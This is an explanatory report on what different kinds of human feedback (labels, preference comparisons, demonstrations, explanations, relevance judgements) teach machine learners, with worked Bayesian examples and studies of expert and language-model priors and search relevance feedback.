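# What human feedback teaches a machine learner, with and without reasons

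## Kinds of human feedback and what each one tells a learner

Many machine learning systems learn at least part of their task from people's judgements. For example, a user marks a search result as relevant, or a paid annotator picks the better of two chatbot answers. A training procedure uses these judgements to adjust a model, the function that maps an input (such as a photograph) to an output (such as a category). In this report, the teacher is the person who gives the feedback, whether annotator, user or trainer, and the learner is the model together with its training procedure.

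Feedback for language models is usually a choice between two outputs, given without a reason. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 141 papers in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* and argued that such choices use only a small part of what people could convey. These choices are still popular because making one takes seconds, while giving a reason takes longer and needs software that can accept it. The practical question is therefore what judgements without reasons can teach, and whether a larger number of them can make up for the missing reasons.

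### One plant, several kinds of feedback

Suppose an agronomist wants software to recognise which of her photographs show a healthy plant. By accident, she photographed most of the healthy plants on a grey bench and most of the diseased ones on a black bench.

A label assigns a photograph of a leaf to a category, such as healthy or diseased, but does not indicate which part of the picture determined the category. A model can therefore reproduce most of the labels by using either the leaf or the bench in the picture. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) describes a leaf-classification task in which standard models had relied on the nutrient solution behind the leaf and did poorly outside the laboratory.

 

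Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, tested how well a model could classify leaf photographs from the background alone. PlantVillage is a public collection of 54,305 leaf photographs in 38 classes of crop and disease. Noyan trained an off-the-shelf classifier on just eight pixels taken from the edge of each picture, which hold no information about disease. It reached 49.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 2.6%. Training on eight pixels from pictures of handwritten digits gave 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Noyan also reports that an earlier network's accuracy fell from 99% to 31% when its makers tested it on photographs from other sources. Models trained on labels do not always fail this way. The leaf classifier in *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) classified 771 of 772 laboratory photographs correctly and detected 324 of 336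 diseased leaves from outside PlantVillage, though the second figure does not account for false alarms.

Later the agronomist searches the collection for pictures to show to growers, and marks each result as relevant or not. In a relevance judgement, a person states whether an item or feature matters for their purpose. "Not relevant" might mean that the plant is diseased, that the species is wrong or that the picture is blurred.

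Now suppose that the software also steers a camera along the rows and decides which plants to inspect. It is now an agent, a system that acts, and she can give it evaluative feedback, which is a positive or negative signal about something it has just done. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a trainer who watches the agent and responds at once to its decisions, without performing the task. A "no" doesn't specify what the agent should have done instead. The signal also depends on the trainer's expectations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) cites studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to what they expected.

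In a preference comparison, she sees two photographs, or two recorded runs of the camera, and picks the better one without giving a reason. Her choice shows only which of the two she prefers, and both may be bad. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the limits of such comparisons with a robot that can reach a goal by walking around a rug or across it. If the teacher prefers the path around the rug, the learner can rule out every scoring of paths that rewards walking over the rug. It learns nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. Similarly, if both photographs were taken on the grey bench, the learner can't find out from her choice whether the bench matters to her.

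A correction improves on what the system did, as when she moves a photograph from the healthy pile to the diseased one. For a demonstration, she inspects a row herself while the software records her actions. In the rug example, a demonstration rules out more scorings than the comparison does, including those that treat reaching the goal as bad, because the learner treats her path as a choice among all the paths she could have taken. That inference is only as good as the learner's assumption about what her alternatives were, and nobody observes those alternatives. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that demonstrations require someone who can do the task well, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

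Finally, she can explain that the plant is diseased because of the brown rings on its lower leaves, and that the bench is irrelevant. An explanation is feedback that gives the basis for a judgement by naming a feature, marking a part or stating a reason in words. When it names the features the judgement depends on, it is called feature feedback. Because it is about the rule itself, it also applies to photographs she has never seen, but it doesn't specify how much weight each feature has or which pixels count as a brown ring.

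| Kind of feedback | In the plant case | What it concerns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Diseased" | One photograph | Which part of the picture mattered |
| Relevance judgement | "Not what I am looking for" | One item or feature, given a purpose | Why an item fails the purpose |
| Evaluative feedback | "No" after the camera skips a plant | One action, or a few recent ones | The better action |
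| Preference comparison | "The left one is better" | A pair | Whether either is good; anything the two share |
| Correction | Moving a photograph to the other pile | One output and its improvement | Why the change was necessary |
| Demonstration | Inspecting a row herself | A whole course of action | Which of her habits were essential |
| Explanation | "Brown rings; ignore the bench" | The rule | Exact weights, exceptions, the match between words and pixels |

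No kind of feedback is always best. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated learner request whichever kind was expected to be most informative, demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained agents on six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. Descriptive feedback, which assigns a value to a whole group of similar situations, generally worked best, though demonstrations did better in a swimming task. A program generated all of that feedback from a known score, so the results are evidence of what each kind can convey, but hardly any evidence of what people can provide.

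More detailed feedback can also take much longer to give. In *A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching*, Taneja, Sikka and Goel (2022) asked teachers to label short texts, mark the important and unimportant words, and approve substitutes for the important ones. The extra feedback took roughly four times as long per example for one teacher and eight times for the other, and both teachers had co-written the paper.

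### Prior, likelihood and the size of an answer

A learner with several candidate rules can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to update the weight it gives each one as judgements come in. The prior is the weight the learner gives a candidate before seeing the teacher's new feedback, and the likelihood is the probability the candidate assigns to that feedback. The learner multiplies the two for each candidate, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the weights add up to 1. The new weight, called the posterior, becomes the prior for the next judgement.

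Suppose a learner has two candidate rules: plants with spotted leaves are diseased (the leaf rule), or plants on a black bench are diseased (the bench rule). Bench colour is easy to detect, so the bench rule starts with a weight of 0.75 and the leaf rule with 0.25. The agronomist mislabels one plant in ten. She now labels a spotted plant on the grey bench as diseased. That label has a probability of 0.9 under the leaf rule and 0.1 under the bench rule. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.225 for the leaf rule and 0.075 for the bench rule. Dividing by their sum, 0.3, raises the leaf rule to 0.75 and lowers the bench rule to 0.25.

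If the same plant had been on the black bench, both rules would have given her label a probability of 0.9, so the probability of the leaf rule would have stayed at 0.25, even after a thousand more photographs like that one.

*A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) builds a learning algorithm on the same arithmetic. If the teacher is right with probability p, the algorithm multiplies the weight of every candidate that fits the feedback by p, and the weight of every other candidate by 1 − p.

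The standard unit of information is the bit, which is the amount provided by a reliable answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally probable beforehand. Such an answer about the rule eliminates half of a set of equally weighted candidates, so ten of them identify one rule among 1,024. If the teacher errs one time in ten, each answer provides only about 0.53 bits. The label on the spotted plant on the black bench may provide a full bit about that photograph, if health and disease were equally likely, but none about whether the rule depends on the leaf or the bench.

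### A likelihood for comparisons

To use a preference comparison in Bayes' rule, the learner needs a probability for each possible choice. The common source is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score r and makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

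If A and B have equal scores, the probability that the teacher picks A is 0.5. If A scores one point more than B, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. With a three-point difference, it is about 0.95. The model therefore allows for some inconsistency. When the scores differ by one point, the teacher will pick the lower-scoring option about 27 times in 100.

Suppose one candidate scores the left photograph one point higher than the right, and another scores the right one point higher than the left. If the two candidates start with equal weight and the agronomist picks the left photograph, the first candidate's weight rises to 0.73 and the second's falls to 0.27. Most software skips the full calculation and searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. A function fitted this way to human judgements is called a reward model. Developers use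 it to score a chatbot's answers during training.

Jeon and colleagues multiply the scores by a number, β, that represents the teacher's reliability. At β = 0, the teacher is equally likely to choose either option. As β approaches infinity, each choice implies that the chosen option scores at least as high as the other. They extend the same exponential form to larger sets of options so that one formula covers demonstrations, corrections and spoken instructions, though they acknowledge that some kinds of feedback will not fit.

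### Who picks the question, and who knows there is one

In passive learning, the learner trains on examples it did not choose, such as 500 photographs drawn at random and labeled by the agronomist. In active learning, the learner chooses what to ask the teacher about, typically the photographs for which its predictions are least certain. In interactive machine learning, a person sees what the model does and responds, in repeated rounds. For example, the software sorts the whole collection, the agronomist points out a mistake, and the software sorts again.

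Researchers differ on whether active learning counts as interactive learning. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, treat active learning as the best-known form of interactive machine learning, but note that it ordinarily shows the teacher nothing of what the model has learned. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe distinguish the two. Their interactive algorithm cannot ask the teacher direct questions and can only propose a complete model for the teacher to accept or correct.

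A model that has learned the bench rule confidently labels a spotted plant on the grey bench "healthy", so a procedure that selects uncertain cases will tend to skip the photograph that would expose the error. An agronomist can find it if she looks through the photographs the model labelled healthy. Some systems combine the approaches. The text classifier of Taneja and colleagues ranks examples by uncertainty, then shows its five most probable categories and the importance of each word before the teacher answers.

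All the feedback described so far is explicit, meaning that the teacher gives it on purpose through an interface made for it. A system infers implicit feedback from things people do for their own purposes, such as clicking. Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018), in *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, trace the distinction to information retrieval, the study of search. Of the 19 systems they reviewed, eight used explicit feedback, seven used implicit feedback and four used both. Clicks take no extra effort from the teacher, but they are harder to interpret. The agronomist may open a photograph because the plant looks ill, or because the photograph came first on the page.

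Even explicit feedback can mean different things depending on whether someone asked for it. Metz, Lindner and colleagues note that when feedback is optional, silence can mean agreement, and that users who press thumbs up or thumbs down on a chatbot's answer tend to have found it very good or very bad. A designer who treats these ratings as representative will overestimate how common strong opinions are.

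## Human judgements as a prior over models

The agronomist's judgement that bench colour is irrelevant applies to every photograph, whereas her label "diseased" is evidence about only one plant. The judgement is therefore evidence about the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions.

The difference is easiest to see in a linear model, which has one weight for each feature. The model predicts by multiplying each feature's value by its weight and adding up the results. If the agronomist has scored the health of 100 plants and the software measures 800 features of each photograph, the learner has 100 equations and 800 unknown weights. Infinitely many combinations of weights fit her scores, and most of them would predict badly on new plants. One more score adds one equation that may involve all 800 weights, whereas a reliable judgement that bench colour is irrelevant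 removes an unknown by setting its weight to zero.

Since experts make mistakes, the learner shouldn't fix the weight at zero. It can instead give values near zero a high prior probability, which strong enough evidence from the scores can override. Each combination of weights is a candidate model, and the judgement acts as a prior by changing how probable the candidates are before the learner sees any scores.

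### Prior knowledge or earlier data

The agronomist presumably knows that benches are irrelevant because she has seen healthy and diseased plants on many of them. What the learner treats as a prior is her summary of earlier data. Bayes' rule makes no distinction between the two:

P(weights | scores, judgement) ∝ P(scores | weights) × P(judgement | weights) × P(weights)

The product is the same in any order, so a designer can multiply the last two terms first and call the result an informed prior, or treat the judgement as one more observation alongside the scores. Both conventions are in use. *Integrating Expert Knowledge and Recursive Bayesian Inference* (2025) covers both prior elicitation, which turns an expert's knowledge into prior distributions, and joint models, which handle that knowledge alongside the observations.

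So the name matters much less than two assumptions that often come with it. The first is that the judgement and the scores are independent once the weights are given, which the multiplication requires. An expert who states her opinion before anyone collects the data meets this condition, but one who has looked at the model's output may not. The second, suggested by the word "prior", is that the expert gives her opinion only once, at the start. With 800 features, that would take a very long time, and much of it would be wasted on features that make no difference.

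### Asking an expert about a sparse model

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction*, treat the expert's answers as observations. Their learner first fits the training data, then uses the result to choose what to ask the expert.

The model is sparse, meaning it assumes most features have no effect. Each feature j has a hidden switch γ_j, which is on with probability ρ. If the switch is on, the feature's weight is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. If it is off, the weight is exactly zero. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior, where the spike is the lump of probability at zero. Fitting the model to the training data updates each switch's probability of being on.

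The expert then says whether a feature is relevant, and Daee and colleagues assume that she reports the state of the switch correctly with probability π. Suppose a feature has a 10% chance of being relevant, and an expert who is right 90% of the time says it is. Out of 1,000 such features, 100 would be relevant, and she would correctly mark 90 of them. She would also mark 90 of the 900 irrelevant ones. Half of the features she marks are therefore relevant, so the chance rises from 10% to 50%. If she says the feature is not relevant, the chance falls to about 1%. If an expert who is right only 70% of the time says the feature is relevant, the chance rises from 10% to about 21%.

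When relevant features are rare, a single "relevant" from a good expert therefore doesn't settle whether the feature is relevant. It also doesn't tell the learner how large the feature's weight is or whether the feature raises or lowers the prediction, so the learner must still estimate these from the data. The method also lets experts give a more informative answer by estimating the weight itself, with a margin of error. In simulations, these estimates improved predictions more than relevance answers did, but few people could give them for hundreds of features.

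For each feature it hasn't asked about yet, the algorithm calculates how much its predictions on the training cases would change if the expert answered "relevant" and if she answered "not relevant". It measures each change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and averages the two changes, weighted by the predicted probability of each answer. It then asks about the feature with the largest average change, updates the model with the answer, and repeats the process. Daee and colleagues use fast approximations because an exact calculation would be too slow for a conversation with a person.

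They tested the relevance questions on Yelp restaurant reviews, where the task was to predict the star rating from 465 words. The learner began with 100 rated reviews and a mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings) of 1.2036 on new ones. They then counted how many extra reviews, or how many answers about words, the learner needed to reach a lower error.

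| Error to reach | Extra reviews, random | Extra reviews, chosen by an algorithm | Words, random | Words, chosen by an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 21 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| 1.18 | 94 | 12 | 185 | 25 |
| 1.16 | 241 | 44 | 324 | 85 |

Choosing the words carefully made a large difference. In reaching an error of 1.18, one answer about a well-chosen word was worth nearly four random reviews, or about half of a well-chosen review. The improvements are small, since going from 1.2036 to 1.16 lowers the error by less than 4%.

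The expert in this comparison was a program that answered from a second sparse model, which Daee and colleagues had fitted to the roughly 3,000 remaining Yelp reviews. It gave no answer for words whose relevance was uncertain under that model. Its knowledge therefore came entirely from earlier data, and its answers matched the learner's definition of relevance exactly, which a person's answers would not do as well.

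Daee and colleagues therefore also asked ten students and researchers to mark 824 words and phrases from Amazon reviews of kitchen products as relevant, not relevant or uncertain. They lowered the assumed reliability π to 0.7 and replayed the stored answers to learners that started with 100 reviews. For all ten participants, the error fell faster when the algorithm chose the order of the words than when the order was random.

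### How well people pick useful features

All of this depends on people knowing which features a statistical model needs. It isn't obvious that they do, because a person classifies a news story by understanding it, while a simple text classifier only counts words.

Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, measured how well people can identify informative terms. For each of five classification problems, they used the correct labels of the whole collection to find the 20 most informative words or short phrases. They mixed these with much less informative ones and showed them one at a time to eight people, mostly computer science students, who had not read any of the documents. On average, 58% of the terms that people marked as relevant were among the top 20, and people found 65% of the top 20. The corresponding figures for a classifier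 trained on 50 labelled documents were 35% and 38%. People also agreed with each other fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Judging a term took 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 14.3 seconds for a document. If those times carried over to the Yelp reviews, the 25 answers about words in the table would take about 70 seconds and the 12 chosen reviews nearly three minutes. However, this comparison involves different texts and relies on a simulated expert.

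One participant didn't mark "ct" as relevant to company earnings because she only realised that it stood for "cents" when she read the documents later. Another had no background in finance and often confused earnings reports with reports of acquisitions. Even so, she missed only six of the 20 useful terms and wrongly marked five others. Someone can apparently know which words distinguish a topic without being able to classify the documents reliably.

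Raghavan and colleagues built these judgements into a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two categories. They multiplied the counts of every term marked relevant by ten. The classifier penalises large weights, and a scaled-up term needs a smaller weight to have the same influence, so it incurs a smaller penalty. This has the same effect as a wider prior on that term's weight, although they do not describe it that way. Unmarked terms stay in the model because people overlook some useful ones.

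They then simulated a learner that asked for document labels and term judgements in turn, answering its questions from the stored judgements. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of selected documents that are correct with the share of correct documents selected, and runs from 0 to 1. The largest gain was for stories about Hurricane Mitch, where F1 with seven labelled documents rose from 0.04 to 0.60. Words such as "storm" and "damage" also occur in stories about other hurricanes, but a human reader can immediately recognise the right stories by the name "Mitch". On the other four problems, F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.25.

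Most of these gains shrank as labels accumulated. For telling posts about cars from posts about motorcycles, the term judgements raised F1 from 0.35 to 0.60 with seven labelled documents, but only from 0.71 to 0.73 with 22. This is expected of a prior, whose influence fades as data come in. Poorly targeted terms helped less. For ten news topics, Raghavan and colleagues used every word of a written topic description in place of human judgements. With 22 documents, average F1 rose only from 0.18 to 0.22, and the overall rate of learning was slightly worse than without the description words.

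In *Closing the Loop*, Settles (2011) later developed a training algorithm fast enough to learn from labels on words and documents while the person is still labelling. Theorists have also proved limits on the number of mistakes a learner makes when its teacher names features.

*Interactive Elicitation of Knowledge on Feature Relevance Improves Predictions* (Micallef, Sundin and colleagues, 2016) describes a live system whose questions depended on people's earlier answers. The task was to predict how often other artificial intelligence papers would cite a given paper, based on 457 keywords. The data covered 162 papers, half of them used for training. The 23 participants were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers with at least two years of experience in machine learning. In each of 20 rounds, they saw ten keywords and marked the ones they thought went with more citations.

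The system picked keywords at random for 12 participants. For the other 11, it used a second model that learned from each person's answers. That model assumed keywords from similar papers have similar relevance, and it favoured keywords that were probably relevant or whose relevance was still very uncertain.

All 23 participants gave answers that improved the model's predictions. Mean squared error fell from 0.93 to an average of 0.84, so the share of variation in citations that the model explained rose from about 7% to 16%. An earlier pilot with four participants, *Interactive user intent modeling for eliciting priors of a normal linear model* by Sundin, Micallef and colleagues, found a larger drop, from 0.94 to 0.79. In the main study, the error fell faster in the early rounds when the system chose the keywords (p = 0.026). The test measured the widest gap between the two groups' average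 curves, so it is stronger evidence of faster learning than of a better final model.

Micallef and colleagues change the prior itself. The prior on an unmarked keyword's weight is a bell curve centred on zero, so the weight may be positive or negative. A "yes", which marks the keyword as relevant, cuts off the negative half of the curve and rescales the rest. A "no" doesn't change the prediction model and only affects which keywords come up later. A wrong "yes" does more harm than in Daee's method, because the prior then gives negative weights a probability of zero and no amount of data can make the weight negative. Micallef and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be sensitive to errors in the answers.

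### Counting the same evidence twice

The screen in that study also showed a summary of the training data, with colours indicating how strongly each keyword was associated with citations in the 81 training papers. About 92% of the people who saw random keywords said they had consulted it, as did 75% of those in the other group. The system then treated all their answers as knowledge from outside the data.

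Suppose that, by chance, the few training papers containing a certain keyword are highly cited. The model learns this pattern and the display shows it. A participant who has no opinion about the keyword marks it as relevant after seeing the display. The learner counts her answer as separate evidence for the pattern, although it came from the same coincidence, and becomes more confident. This is a form of overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere.

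Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, proposed a way to remove the repeated part. They assume that the user combines what the machine shows her with what she already knows, and that she does so by Bayes' rule. In terms of odds, which are the probability that a feature is relevant divided by the probability that it isn't:

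odds in her answer = odds the machine showed her × strength of her own evidence

The system has the first two quantities, so it can divide one by the other to get the third. It then updates the model using only her own evidence.

In their study, the machine gave the word "best" a probability of 0.89 of being relevant to a product's rating, and users who saw this figure answered 0.90 on average. An answer of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9, and the machine's odds were about 8.1. The ratio is 1.1, so by this reasoning a user who gave that answer added almost no evidence of her own, and the probability should go to 0.90. A system that treated her answer as independent evidence would multiply 9 by 8.1 and arrive at nearly 99%. By contrast, the machine showed 0.16 for the word "recommend" and users answered 0.74, which implies that their own evidence favoured relevance by about 15 to 1.

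Daee and colleagues ran the study with 48 students and researchers and excluded three who had skipped most questions or rushed. The participants used sliders to rate the relevance of 70 keywords from Amazon kitchen reviews. The sliders started at zero for 23 participants and at the machine's estimates from 500 training reviews for the other 22.

Without any feedback, the mean squared error on new reviews was 1.835. Feedback from people who had not seen the machine's estimates lowered it to 1.749, and uncorrected feedback from people who had seen them lowered it to 1.744. Correcting the second group's feedback lowered the error further, to 1.705, and improved the predictions for each of the 22 participants. On average, the correction helped more for the 12 who said they had considered the machine's estimates. The correlation between the second group's answers and those estimates was 0.46 before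 the correction and close to zero afterwards.

Showing people the estimates therefore did no measurable harm here, even without the correction, but the uncorrected system benefited less from their answers than it could have. One round of feedback on one data set can't establish how large this difference would be elsewhere.

The assumption about how people reason is also doubtful. Participants who hadn't seen the machine's figure for "best" gave it 0.80 on average. If that reflects what people know on their own, someone who combined it with the machine's 0.89 by Bayes' rule should have answered about 0.97. The average was 0.90, which looks more like anchoring, the tendency of people to stay close to a number they have been shown. Daee and colleagues mention anchoring as a risk of their sliders. It would affect the comparison group too, because their sliders started at zero. If a user anchors,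 the correction discards some of her own knowledge.

A simpler precaution is to ask for judgements before showing participants anything, as Raghavan and colleagues did. The drawback is that participants may lack knowledge the documents would have given them, as did the one who missed "ct".

### Priors from experts and from language models

Formal elicitation from human experts is still slow. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), which discusses draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes elicitation as an option for very rare diseases and new kinds of treatment, where little earlier data exists. The paper warns of overconfidence and anchoring, and recommends structured procedures in which experts practise on calibration questions and revise their estimates after seeing anonymous summaries of other experts' estimates.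 Other work tries to make the expert's part easier. *elicito* (2025) presents a software package that uses simulation to find priors that match an expert's expectations, which the expert can state as observable results instead of parameters. *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (2025) discusses a method that infers a prior from decisions experts make in their normal work, so they need no statistics. A prior can also come from users' edits to a system's written guesses about their preferences.

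Since 2024, several groups have asked a language model the questions. In *AutoElicit* (2024), the language model acts as a domain expert and returns prior distributions, and human experts can add guidance in plain words. These priors improved predictions when there were few labelled examples, including on a private data set about urinary tract infections.

The closest relative of Daee's relevance questions is the method of Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*. A language model scores the importance of every feature on a short scale, such as 1 to 5, and the scores set the prior probability that each switch in a spike-and-slab model is on:

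prior probability for feature j = s × (score of j)^η / (average of all scores^η)

Here s is the overall share of features expected to matter, and η determines how much the scores count. With s = 0.1, η = 1 and an average score of 2, a feature with a score of 5 starts with a 25% probability of mattering, and one with a score of 1 starts with 5%. At η = 0 every feature starts at 10%, as if nobody had scored them. The learner estimates η from the data, so it can discount all the scores if they fit the data badly. Daee's method, by contrast, fixes the expert's reliability in advance.

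Skinner and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulated features, of which 20 mattered, and artificial scores whose quality they could control. With 100 cases and fairly accurate scores, the error in the estimated weights was about a quarter of the same model's error without scores. Random scores gave almost the same results as no scores. An earlier method that uses cross-validation to decide how far to trust the scores did up to 1.64 times worse than its own baseline when the scores were poor. On real data about kidney injury, asking the language model directly for probabilities gave worse predictions than using no language model, which is why they ask for a ranking on a scale.

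Other studies suggest that language models have the same weakness with numbers. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler and Hellton, 2025) found that the models could identify the direction of an association, but their more specific priors were often too confident. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) compared such priors with the best standard priors that use no outside knowledge. With 20 training cases, the language model's estimates clearly improved predictions on six of 18 outside problems and made them worse by more than 5% on four. The weights fell inside the model's 95% ranges anywhere from 10% to 100% of the time. Most of these tests used one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a stronger one might do better.

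In the worked example above, a second expert as good as the first would raise the feature's chance from 50% to 90% if the two make their mistakes independently. Zou and Liu found that language models do not, with error correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased questions and models from two companies. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, and a method that treated the 20 as independent became confidently wrong because it was double counting the same opinion.

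Much of the shared error arose because the models' answers described how each feature relates to the outcome on its own. A weight in a linear model describes a feature's effect when the other features are held constant. The two can be quite different when features overlap, as floor area and number of rooms do in house prices. Human teachers may well confuse them too. Micallef and colleagues asked participants how each feature relates to the outcome on its own, then used the answers to constrain weights that describe its effect with the others held constant.

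A language model may also have seen the data set during training, in which case its "prior" repeats the cases that the learner will use. Skinner and colleagues' method requires that this has not happened. Zou and Liu checked for the problem using New York house sales from May and June 2026, which were too recent for the language model to have seen. Its prior still cut prediction error by 5.8% when the learner had 20 sales to learn from, but the advantage had disappeared by 100 sales. The model may well have been using knowledge of how size and location affected prices in earlier years, but that is legitimate prior knowledge, which a human estate agent would also use.

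## Relevance judgements in search, classification and image segmentation

People who search a collection usually judge whole documents instead of single words, by marking results as relevant or not relevant. In the 1960s, Joseph Rocchio devised a simple way to learn from these marks for SMART, an early retrieval system. It represents the query and each document as a list of numbers, one per term. It then moves the query towards the documents the searcher wanted and away from the others:

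new query = a × (old query) + b × (mean of relevant documents) − c × (mean of irrelevant documents)

The designer chooses a, b and c. Suppose someone interested in the animal types "jaguar" into a system that counts only the terms "jaguar", "car" and "cat", so her query is (1, 0, 0). The pages she marks as relevant average one "jaguar" and three "cat", or (1, 0, 3). The pages she marks as irrelevant average (1, 4, 0). With weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.25, the new query is:

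- jaguar: 1 + 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.5
- car: 0 + 0.75 × 0 − 0.25 × 4 = −1
- cat: 0 + 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 0 = 2.25

Most systems set negative weights to zero, which leaves (1.5, 0, 2.25). To score a page, the system multiplies each term's count by its weight in the query and adds the results. The average relevant page and the average irrelevant page both scored 1 under the old query, but under the new one the relevant page scores 8.25 and the irrelevant page scores 1.5.

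The searcher never said that "cat" was the word that mattered. The rule adds every term in the relevant pages in proportion to its count, so if those pages also mentioned Brazil twice on average, "Brazil" would enter the query with a weight of 1.5, the same as "jaguar", even though she may be interested in jaguars anywhere. Marking more pages would correct this only if her results included pages about jaguars in other places, or Brazilian pages she doesn't want.

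Some systems assume, without asking the searcher, that the top results are relevant. A query about copper mines can then drift towards Chile if the first few documents all describe Chilean mines.

Marking a page as irrelevant also lowers the weight of every word in it, including words the searcher wants. In the example, marking the car pages as irrelevant lowered the weight of "jaguar" by 0.25. Designers usually make c much smaller than b, and many set it to zero.

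### From marks to probabilities

In 1976, Stephen Robertson and Karen Spärck Jones published a probabilistic way to use the same marks. Their method estimates how strongly the presence of each term indicates that a document is relevant:

weight of a term = log [ p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ]

Here p is the probability that a relevant document contains the term, and q is the probability that an irrelevant one does. The system adds up the weights of the query terms that a document contains and ranks documents by the total.

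Suppose the searcher marks five pages as relevant and five as irrelevant, and "cat" appears in four of the relevant pages and one of the irrelevant ones. The method adds 0.5 to each count so that a zero can't produce an infinite weight. The odds that a page contains "cat" are then 4.5 to 1.5 among relevant pages and 1.5 to 4.5 among irrelevant ones. The first odds are nine times the second, so the weight of "cat" is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. "Jaguar" appears in all ten pages, so its weight is zero, whereas Rocchio's rule raised it. In practice, systems often treat the rest of the collection as irrelevant, which makes "jaguar" informative again.

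"Brazil" would also get 2.2 if it appeared on the same pages as "cat". The method assumes that terms occur independently within the relevant documents and within the irrelevant ones. If "paw" and "feline" always appear alongside "cat", the method counts one piece of evidence three times.

Relevance marks can also serve as labels for a classifier with two categories, relevant and irrelevant. The classification counterpart of Rocchio's rule computes the mean of each category and assigns a new document to the category whose mean is nearer. It works badly when a category has two separate clusters. For example, pages that say "Burma" and pages that say "Myanmar" concern the same country, but their mean may resemble neither group.

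Sørig, Collignon and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Rich and Explicit Feedback for Exploratory Search*, trained a naive Bayes classifier, which learns how often each word occurs in each category and ranks documents by their probability of being relevant. The classifier could learn from marks on whole documents, which acted as ordinary labels, and from highlighted passages, which changed its prior for the words they contained. A program performed 60 search tasks on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles, giving feedback on five articles in each of ten rounds. Highlights alone produced better rankings than marks alone on all three measures, and also did better than the two combined.

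The last result is surprising, since the combination includes everything in the highlights. Sørig and colleagues suggest that a mark on a whole document is a noisier signal because it also covers the parts that made no difference. However, their simulated user highlighted every passage that experts had marked as relevant, and few real searchers would be so thorough.

### What people mark and what they leave unmarked

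Many search systems treat unmarked results as irrelevant. Tripathi, Medlar and Głowacka (2019), in *How Relevance Feedback is Framed Affects User Experience, but not Behaviour*, tested whether it matters if people mark the relevant results or the irrelevant ones. They analysed data from 20 computer science students, most of them finishing a master's degree. Each student sorted ten search results for each of five queries twice, once by flagging the relevant papers and once by flagging the irrelevant ones. The students were instructed to treat every paper as either relevant or irrelevant.

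When the students rated how natural each method felt, they were about twice as likely to favour positive flagging as negative flagging. In the final questionnaire, 14 preferred positive flagging, four preferred negative flagging and two had no preference. Their behaviour hardly differed, though. With positive flags they took 4.2 minutes per task and identified 5.87 relevant papers on average, compared with 4.0 minutes and 6.02 papers with negative flags. When a student judged the same paper twice, the two verdicts matched in 89.7% of cases, but different students often disagreed about which papers were relevant. A system that pools marks from many people may therefore learn a compromise that suits few of them.

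Tripathi and colleagues conclude that systems can safely infer which results are irrelevant from the ones users mark as relevant. That holds when users have looked at every result and know how the system will interpret an unchecked box. On an ordinary results page, a paper may be unmarked because nobody read it.

One could also argue that the system should learn more from negative marks than from positive ones. If the query is good, most of the top results are relevant, so a "not relevant" mark is less expected. When 80% of results are relevant, a "relevant" mark provides 0.32 bits of information about that result, and a "not relevant" mark provides 2.32 bits.

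Which results people choose to comment on can also be informative. Parikh and Grauman, in *Implied Feedback* (2013), give the example of someone who wants a picture of a white furry puppy and sees a white kitten, an elephant and an angry white dog. She will probably say "not like this" about the dog, because it is close enough to be worth correcting. A standard system would then put the pictures least like the dog first, so it might show her elephants.

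Parikh and Grauman collected about 1,200 pieces of feedback for each of three collections (outdoor scenes, celebrity faces and shoes) from about 60 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a target picture and eight random ones, and gave an imaginary partner a clue by commenting on one of the eight. They then trained a ranking function on how similar the chosen picture was to the target, compared with how similar the seven pictures the worker passed over were.

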